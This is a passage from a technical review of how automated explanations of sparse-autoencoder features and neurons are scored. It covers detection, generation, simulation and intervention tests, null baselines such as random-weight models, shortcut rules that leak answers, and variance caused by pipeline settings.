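Even a correct explanation may fail to distinguish a feature from its neighbours. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. If two features share a label and fire on the same test texts, detection must give them the same score.

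McCann proposes a *discrimination score*. For a feature $f$ and a similar feature $g$, the test takes one text that activates $f$ but not $g$ and another that activates $g$ but not $f$, then checks whether the scorer judges $f$'s explanation to fit the first text better. The score is the share of correct choices across several similar features. An explanation that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5. With McCann's settings, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection, and McCann has not yet tried it with a model as scorer.

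The labels in this collection are probably more repetitive than usual, because nearly all of the most common ones concern grammatical number or gender. The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" come from two models and 18 layers, and a model may well represent the same information in several layers. Shared labels matter more within one layer, where someone who wants to amplify or remove a feature needs to know which one to pick.

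### Writing new inputs from the explanation

Another way to find near misses is to have a model write texts from the explanation alone, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit, and then check whether those texts activate the feature. A model given the explanation "the word 'stop'" is likely to mention a bus stop in one of its texts. EleutherAI requested ten texts for each of 300 explanations, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, the model wrote texts that did not activate the feature.

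Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, applied this idea to vision models. An image generator turns the explanation into a set of pictures, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. One score is the AUROC, with the neuron's own activation as $s$ and the generated images as the activating set. The other is the difference in mean activation, measured in standard deviations of the control activations:

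$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

*CoSy* checked its method on output neurons, whose correct labels are the classes the network learned to recognise. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the true labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random labels had 0.47 and −0.11. Generated images activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class. *LINE* still used CoSy as a benchmark in 2026.

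For language models, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined generated and natural texts. Their *clarity* score compares activations on texts written from the description with activations on random natural texts:

$$\text{clarity} = |\,2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1\,|$$

A clarity of 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Because the score is an absolute value, neurons that represent a concept with a low activation can also score high.

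Two other FADE scores use only natural texts. A model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept, and FADE discards the 1s. This seems sensible, since GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the 0s and 79% of the 2s but only 45% of the 1s. *Responsiveness* applies the clarity formula to the remaining texts. *Purity* is the average precision of those texts when ranked by activation, which falls when texts without the concept are among those that activate the feature most. The fourth score, *faithfulness*, comes from changing the feature while the model runs.

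One of their examples shows what the generated texts add. A feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are both high because the activating texts contain "belt" and the word is rare elsewhere. Clarity is low because a writer asked for texts about belts has little reason to use the idiom.

Generation tests have the opposite weakness, because they miss explanations that are too narrow. Every picture of a black cat activates a neuron for cats, so "black cat" scores perfectly even though it leaves out other cats. An explanation that mentions "don't stop" but omits "won't stop" would also pass. Purity can catch such omissions, because texts containing "won't stop" would activate the feature strongly but count as lacking the described concept. A generation test is therefore best used together with natural texts that activate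 the feature.

A feature may also fail to fire on generated texts because of how they were written. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features that didn't fire on any of the newly generated texts, even though their explanations scored above 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. Three of these features may have failed to fire because the texts began with the words meant to activate them.

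### Training explainers on the scores

An explainer trained to do well on one test may do poorly on what that test doesn't measure. Puri and colleagues applied FADE to descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced with an explainer trained on simulation scores. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions had slightly lower clarity but much better responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to the explainer's training on simulation scores, which is plausible, but another possible reason is that they had used FADE to improve their own prompts.

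Some systems use test results to revise explanations without training a model. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. It scores its explanation on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal, then revises the explanation to try to improve the weakest scores. After up to four rounds, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

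These win rates are weaker evidence than they look. If four revisions compete with one original and all five are equally good, a revision will come first 80% of the time by chance. The individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one original explanation described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent discovered that it responds to informal French.

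In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the explainer. They insert a feature's direction as an activation into one of the explainer's early layers, and the explainer writes a description without reading example texts. They first trained it to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia, then improved it with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely.

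To decide which answer was better, they sampled six explanations for each feature and had another model write four texts from each. An explanation's reward was the highest activation that any of its four texts produced:

$$\text{reward}(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a(t)$$

Here $T_e$ is the set of texts written from explanation $e$, and $a(t)$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The preferred answer was the explanation with the highest reward. The rejected answer was usually the best of those scoring at least 15% lower, so that the explainer had to learn from close alternatives. The researchers repeated the procedure once with the improved explainer.

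This reward can miss both kinds of error. "The word 'stop'" would get full reward if one of its four texts happened to contain "don't stop", and an explanation is not penalized for omitting contexts where the feature also fires. The reward also favors naming the strongest trigger over describing the full range. One trained explanation lists specific programming files and terms, and a text written from it reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records for that feature. Although He and colleagues count this as a success, a text that activates a feature unusually strongly may be a poor guide to where it normally fires.

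When He and colleagues sampled more candidates per feature, the explanations became better at producing activating texts but worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. They conclude that optimizing for maximum activation reduces "broad semantic fidelity".

SAEExplainer was tested on 300 new features in each of six layers by counting how many of ten newly written texts activated the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. It beat the best competing explanations, which included some by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every layer, by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. The evaluation used different prompts from the training, but the evaluation and the training reward were both generation tests. A second test compared generated activating texts with generated negatives, but its prompt asked for negatives "completely unrelated" to the explanation, so it did little to check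 for explanations that are too broad.

SAEExplainer's gains are smaller on the output test, which differs from its training reward. For this test, the researchers amplified a feature and asked a judge which of three sets of model outputs matched the feature's explanation. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, SAEExplainer led the original Neuronpedia explanations by 24.5 points on the generation test but by only 6.7 on the output test. It led GPT-5's explanations by 6.0 points on the output test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 12.

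The human check is the best evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on the kind of scoring used in training. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all, and chose the one they thought would activate it. Guessing would average 25 correct answers, while the annotators averaged 43.7 with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with the original Neuronpedia explanations.

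The gain of nearly 13 answers over the explanations it learned to imitate is too large to put down to chance. The lead of 3 answers over Claude could be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 answers if the 50 questions are treated as independent. The annotators also saw only strongly activating texts, so their answers don't show whether the explanations cover the weaker activations that the reward excluded.

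## What a score is worth against a baseline

A simulation score of 0.5 or a detection score of 0.8 is hard to judge on its own. In principle, guessing gives 0 on simulation and 0.5 on detection, but scores can be far above these values even when there is nothing correct to find. A score obtained under those conditions is a null baseline. Researchers have measured null baselines by corrupting correct explanations, scrambling the subject model or its SAE, and scoring test items without the explanation.

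### Metrics that miss a wrong explanation

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* starts with a neuron that fires on pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU) of four explanations. IoU is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

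| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Only IoU gives the correct explanation a higher score than all the others.

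The researchers built two general tests on this idea and applied them to 18 metrics. Both tests start from correct labels, which mark the inputs that fit the right explanation. In the *missing-labels test*, the researchers delete each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. In the *extra-labels test*, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too generic. The neuron's activations stay the same, so the score should fall. If neuron $k$ has activations $a_k$, correct labels $c_k$ and altered labels $c'_k$, a metric $s$ detects the change when

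$$s(a_k, c'_k) < s(a_k, c_k) - 0.001$$

with every metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric must detect both kinds of change for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations where a neuron matches a concept perfectly.

Five metrics pass: Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Several commonly used metrics fail. For some of the metrics, this table gives the average share of real neurons for which the metric detected each change.

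| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Correlation passes on an ordinary sample of inputs but fails on the top-and-random samples that OpenAI used for simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on activating inputs and accuracy on non-activating inputs. Detection accuracy equals balanced accuracy when the test has equal numbers of both kinds of input, so it has the same weakness on generic explanations. The mean activation difference, one of *CoSy*'s two scores, has the opposite weakness.

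Most of these failures happen because the neurons rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 texts out of 10,000, and an explanation covers those 10 plus 10 others. Half of the texts it covers are wrong, so IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. But the explanation still classifies all 10 activating texts and 9,980 of the 9,990 others correctly, so balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.9995. For neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, extra labels noticeably lower every metric except recall. SAE features usually fire much less often than that.

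Choosing a better metric therefore solves only part of the problem. Correlation needs a sample in which the concept appears at its natural rate, which for a rare feature means scoring many texts. The two tests are also only a minimum requirement. They use random errors, whereas a real explainer tends to err toward a related concept. However, the results were almost identical when real broader categories replaced the random extra labels.

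A further check used neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, to measure how consistently each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores close to 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but its score fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

### Subject models with random weights

An explanation can also correctly describe a feature that the subject model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before any training. For the second, they replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random noise that had the same mean and variance.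 For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

The researchers trained separate SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. As a control that should score at chance, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The word "papers" then had a different vector every time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

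In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic's researchers had found in 2023 that these scores clearly separated trained from random models with a single layer. A clear gap in a small model may therefore not hold in a large one.

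Single-token features in the random models explain much of the result. One feature of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training devices or Asics shoes. Another fires on "papers", including abrasive papers and a driver's vehicle documents. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that token.

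A small piece of algebra shows why random weights need not destroy such directions. Suppose an activation $x$ is a mixture of a few directions out of many, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments these seemed to make the activations even sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in full-sized models.

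An explanation such as "the word 'papers'" correctly describes which inputs activate a feature in the untrained model, so the fuzzing test is working properly when it gives that explanation a high score. But the score doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the feature is part of an interesting computation, which people who compare SAEs by their average scores often want to infer.

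To separate the trained features from the random ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $A_v$ is the feature's total activation on token $v$ across its top examples, the *token entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{A_v}{\sum_u A_u}$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. With base-2 logarithms, one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features followed no pattern, so the measure is useful only alongside the fuzzing score. Only the trained model had features high on both.

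The researchers describe this measure as preliminary. A feature that fires on eight unrelated word fragments would also have an entropy of 3, so high entropy doesn't necessarily mean a feature is abstract. But the measure does reveal a difference that the average fuzzing score didn't.

### Random feature directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the subject model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers trained some SAEs with the encoder frozen at random values and others with the decoder frozen in the same way. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting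 point.

Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each SAE for a layer of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini explained each feature and then sorted 50 activating and 50 random texts. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87. The researchers take this as evidence that such scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The comparison is less damaging to detection scores than it first appears. The soft-frozen SAE had a fully trained encoder, and an input explanation is about when a feature fires, which is the encoder's job. The decoder also had more freedom than "random" suggests. If $w$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a real feature of the model at right angles to it, training can reach

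$$v = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

This vector satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction may have learned a lot.

The SAE with the random encoder is a stricter baseline for input claims, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still notable for features with untrained activation patterns, but it leaves a clear gap.

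The interpretability scores also come from a single training run of each SAE. For other measures, Korznikov and colleagues trained three SAEs of each kind. The fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, and a single feature from them identified a concept such as a person's profession significantly better in 21 of 30. The baselines come close on several measures but do not generally match the trained SAEs. The researchers present their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs.

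### Scoring the items without the explanation

A scorer's answers are evidence about an explanation only if the scorer needed the explanation to get them right. Chen tested this with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text. One rule just counts the marked tokens in fuzzing items.

The rule works because of how Neuronpedia's software places the marks. In an activating text, it marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's peak. In every non-activating text, it marks the same number of tokens, which is the average number of tokens with any activation per activating text, rounded up. Active tokens below the 30% threshold count towards that average but are not marked in the activating texts, so the non-activating texts usually have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

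For one feature of GPT-2 small, number 24047, the stored test looks like this:

| Items | Number of items | Marked tokens in each | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 20 | 1 | yes |
| Non-activating texts | 5 | 2 | no |

The rule answers "no" whenever an item has two marks, the number reserved here for non-activating texts. It gets all 25 items right, whatever the explanation is.

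Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features, the count rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. The rule has an advantage because Chen supplies the number of marks that the non-activating texts have. A version that instead looks for the largest number of marks in each test reached 0.905. Chen then fixed that version before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of 27 tests from Gemma-2-2B, its lead was too uncertain to be conclusive.

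Newer software has a similar flaw. By default, EleutherAI's current code marks the same position in every non-activating text, but only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that checks this position scores 0.978.

Simulation scores can also be high without an explanation. Neuronpedia stores many examples as 17-token excerpts centred on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91% of activating excerpts. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on the ninth token of 20 excerpts and nowhere in five others. Predicting 1 on the ninth token of all 25 and 0 everywhere else would give a correlation of 0.89. On the real excerpts, this rule gave an average correlation of 0.732.

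OpenAI's top-and-random sets offer a different kind of credit. Chen splits the simulation score into a part from differences within texts and a part from differences between them:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \eta\hat\eta\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's mean, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' means. The number $\eta^2$ is the share of the real activations' variance that comes from differences between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. If a simulator gives every token in a text the same value, the first term vanishes and $\hat\eta$ is 1. Its score can then be as high as $\eta$, even though it doesn't predict which tokens within a text activate the neuron.

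For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4 scored as simulator. Predicting a 1 on every token of the five top-activating texts, which come first in OpenAI's files, scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see the order of the files, so it could not have used this rule. An explanation that identifies the right texts also deserves some credit, but a single pooled score does not show how much of that credit is for finding texts and how much is for finding tokens.

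### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

If a rule beats the scorers, the items leak their answers, but the scorers may not be using the leak. Chen tested this with fuzzing items in which the marks on non-activating texts were copied from activating texts of the same length. The number and position of the marks then carried no information, and the count rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only −0.001 from its earlier 0.861, so it was evidently not getting its score by counting marks. Gemma 3 27B, which replaced a retired Gemini model, improved by 0.028, though a quarter of its responses were unusable.

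One sign that a scorer might follow a cue was that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Such texts may be harder, but Llama accepted them only 3.6 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

For simulation, Chen replaced the centred excerpts with 64-token windows cut at random offsets from ordinary web text. A baseline that always predicts the middle token then scored 0.003. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features, and the real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

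These results are good evidence that explanations contain information about their own features and that scorers use it. Differences within texts also accounted for 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331, so Jev was not just recognising which texts were active.

The effect on published rankings is less certain. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the centred excerpts and the clean windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen's pre-specified test did not show that the position cue reordered them. But the test may not be very sensitive. When Chen planted a position cue, scores rose but the ranking hardly moved, so there was no reordering for the test to detect.

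Chen also rescored two Gemma-2-9B SAEs whose published median fuzzing scores were 0.76 and 0.73. Removing the mark cues changed the gap between them by only 0.004, so the shortcuts give little reason to reverse the published ranking. But the rescoring also gives little reason to trust that ranking, because Llama, running on Chen's own machines, did not reproduce it with or without the cues.

Absolute scores are harder to defend than rankings. Jev scored 0.084 higher on 17-token windows than on 64-token ones, while centring the peak made almost no difference. Two explanations may therefore be equally good even if one has a simulation score of 0.45 on short excerpts and the other has 0.38 on long ones.

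### Pipeline settings and the explainer

A shortcut present in every test raises all the scores, so comparing tests will not reveal it. Van der Ben and colleagues studied the opposite problem, how much scores vary when researchers change settings that should not matter. They changed the text collection, the sample of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared the resulting variation with the differences between three SAE designs.

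The settings together accounted for more variation than the SAE design on every metric. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the text collection accounted for 50% and the design for 11%, its largest share anywhere.

Some of this variation averages out over many features, but changing the text collection can also shift the average. The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. If a paper reports 0.70 for a new SAE and quotes 0.60 for an old one, the new SAE may be better or the texts may be easier. Part of the effect may be legitimate, since a feature for programming code rarely activates on Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain why the ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile and on C4 overlapped less than random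 picks would, since both collections are mostly general web text.

The draw of examples similarly affected which features ranked highest. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, so choosing a feature to study because it scored highly is partly choosing at random. Detection scores were the most consistent when the explainer changed from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini. Stable differences between features made up 75% of the variation in detection scores for Pythia-160M and 85% for Apertus-8B, compared with 30% and 13% for fuzzing.

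These results cover one layer in each of two models, with one scorer and only three SAE designs. A more radical design might stand out more clearly from the noise.

Another way to reduce the noise is to leave out the explainer. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) does this with a test called *intruder detection*. The evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. The activating tokens are highlighted in the four texts, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The number of highlights in the intruder is the average for the activating texts, rounded down, which makes it harder to find the intruder by counting highlights.

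Random guessing would score 20%. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features and averaged 64%, or 78% when the texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The humans did somewhat better than Claude overall, so there is little sign that it relied on patterns people cannot see.

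Intruder detection can help diagnose a low score, but it can't show whether a particular explanation is correct, because the test doesn't include one. If people easily spot the intruder but the explanation scores badly on detection, the feature has a recognisable pattern and the explainer or scorer has probably missed it. If nobody can spot the intruder, a better explainer may not help.

The test also needs its own baseline. An untrained model's single-word features would probably do well on it, because one text without "papers" highlighted is easy to pick out from four that have it.

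### Recommended controls

The control that takes the least work is to score a shuffled explanation on the same items. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that uses no explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation does not beat that rule. This roughly doubles the scoring and adds a negligible amount of work for the rules.

Passing this control shows that an explanation is related to its feature, but not that it is right. On the "don't stop" feature, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would easily beat a shuffled explanation about chess, even though it omits "don't". Taking the replacement explanation from a similar feature would make the test harder, for the same reason that texts activating a similar feature make better negatives than random ones.

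Chen also recommends removing the shortcuts from the items. Researchers should cut texts at random offsets, draw the marks on non-activating texts from the same distribution as those on activating texts, and report the within-text part of a simulation score. They should also start each text with the special token the model expects. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations of GPT-2 small had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was included.

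Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeated draws and set two thresholds for comparisons between papers. Stable differences between features should make up at least half of the variation in scores, and the top features on different draws should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. In their checklist, they ask researchers to report the text collection, how they selected the examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Comparing the wording of explanations is no substitute, because explanations remained similar even when their scores changed a lot.

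Claims about what a model has learned need a different baseline, one that takes more compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely testing a randomised version of the subject model, which means training another SAE on it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their restricted SAEs alongside any new design, with several runs of each where possible. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. They advise reading the gap on each measure separately instead of giving one pass or fail. This fits their own results, in which a random encoder lowered the interpretability scores far more than a soft-frozen decoder did.

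## Intervening on a single component

An explanation can beat every baseline described so far and still concern something the model never uses. Prediction tests compare the explanation with a component's activations, but they ignore what the rest of the model does with those activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units, and adds them up with fixed weights:

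$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = 0,\qquad h_3 = x$$

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

"The value of the input" is a perfect explanation of $h_1$, with a simulation score of 1. But $h_1$ has an output weight of zero, so changing its activation does not affect the network's output. The unit $h_3$ carries the entire signal and has the same activations as $h_1$ on every input. Prediction tests therefore cannot distinguish the two units, even with more inputs. To distinguish them, one has to change each unit's activation while the network runs and look at the output.

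### Ablation scoring

OpenAI's ablation scoring starts from the same simulated activations as the simulation score, but puts them into the running model in place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

$m(x)$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at each position of text $x$. The numerator replaces neuron $n$'s activations with the simulated activations $s(x)$, and the denominator replaces them with the neuron's mean activation $\mu$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over positions. It measures how far apart two distributions are and equals 0 when they are identical. If fixing the neuron at its mean shifts the output by 0.010 on average and using the simulated activations shifts it by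 0.004, the score is 0.6. An explanation that predicts no better than the mean scores 0.

Ablation scoring weights each error by its effect on the output, so a missed activation barely lowers the score if the model hardly uses it. It still tests a claim about inputs, because the explanation only has to predict when the neuron fires, not what its firing does. The score is undefined for a component that does nothing, such as $h_1$, because both divergences are zero. For a neuron with a tiny effect, the score is a ratio of two tiny numbers. The denominator is worth reporting separately because it measures how much the neuron affects the output. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI's researchers mostly used the correlation instead.

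### Swapping in a value from another input

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron whose explanation is "years". The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation substituted. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

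The actual experiments on GPT-2 XL used twelve other tasks, two for each of six concepts. In one, the model names a country's capital, and in another it converts miles to kilometres. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts. The researchers measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the answer that the swapped-in value should produce.

They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had explained them with the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to all of them. On most tasks, neurons chosen this way had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones. Explanations about numbers did better than random, but far worse than a simple rule that picks neurons that fire on the concept's tokens and not on others. Swapping all the neurons affected the answers on every task, but the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron did.

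The simple rule had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves. But GPT-4's explanations barely beat random neurons, which had no such advantage. Someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs or locations would have gained almost nothing from knowing which neurons had those labels. The result is less conclusive about any one neuron. Huang and colleagues regard success on a single task as strong evidence for a causal role, while each failure only lowers confidence, since the neuron may matter in a task that nobody tried.

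### When one component shows nothing

A component can also appear irrelevant because it performs only part of the computation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model finds it partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model stores this position. DAS trains a direction in activation space so that swapping activations along it produces the expected answer.

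No single attention head in the layer where the information mainly emerges gave an accuracy above 0%. The two heads that earlier work had identified as responsible together reached less than 20%, while the layer's full attention output reached about 48%.

A yes-or-no measure makes this problem worse. Suppose ten heads each add 0.35 to the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), for a total of 3.5. Reversing any one head's contribution lowers the total to 2.8, so the model still answers "Mary" and every head scores 0%. Measuring the change in log-odds would show that each head matters. Researchers can also swap groups of increasing size and compare them with random groups of the same size, as Huang and colleagues did.

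Other components may also compensate for the missing one. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that are normally inactive but take over when something upstream changes. If a head adds 3 to the log-odds and a backup head rises from 0 to 2 when the first is removed, the ablation lowers the log-odds by only 1. Removing both heads, or removing the first while holding the backup at 0, lowers them by the full 3. However, holding the backup at 0 combines activations that the model would not produce together.

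### Steering and output-side descriptions

Steering directly tests a claim about how a component affects the model's output, by amplifying the component's activation and reading what the model writes. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths of amplification, which produces 12 texts per feature. A judge model reads a feature's description and three sets of these texts, one from that feature and two from random features, and picks the set that fits the description. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

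The researchers used this test to compare ordinary descriptions, written from activating texts, with descriptions written from the output side. One output-side method, VocabProj, relies on the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token. Applying the same matrix to the feature's direction $v$ gives

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The explainer reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $w$ and describes what they have in common. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random texts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed the most. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and never runs the model, so its descriptions are hypotheses about the feature's effect until steering confirms them.

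Descriptions based on activating texts were usually better at identifying inputs that activate the feature, and output-side descriptions usually did better on the steering test, often by wide margins. For one feature, the activating texts suggested political events and milestones, while the tokens it promoted were about days, weeks and months.

Combining both kinds of evidence helped on both tests. For Gemma-2 features, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. In one exception, Transluce's neuron descriptions, selected by simulation score, remained the best at identifying inputs.

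Even so, the judge picked the right texts only about 66% of the time for the best descriptions of features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. For features in MLP layers, the figure was 45% to 50%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy, so some of these failures may be the judge's errors. An overly broad description can also pass, because random features usually have nothing to do with it. Using features with similar directions instead would make the test harder, as it does for detection.

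Output-side descriptions also helped activate "dead" features, which had not fired on any text in Neuronpedia's data. Prompts built from the descriptions and their lists of tokens activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and most of the successful ones were just the start marker followed by one token from the lists, so the tokens probably contributed more than the written descriptions.

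### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues replaced the judge's choice with a probability. Their scorer reads a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers measure how probable it finds the explanation as the next words. If $z$ is the explanation, $i$ a text written under the intervention and $g$ a text written without it, the score is

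$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

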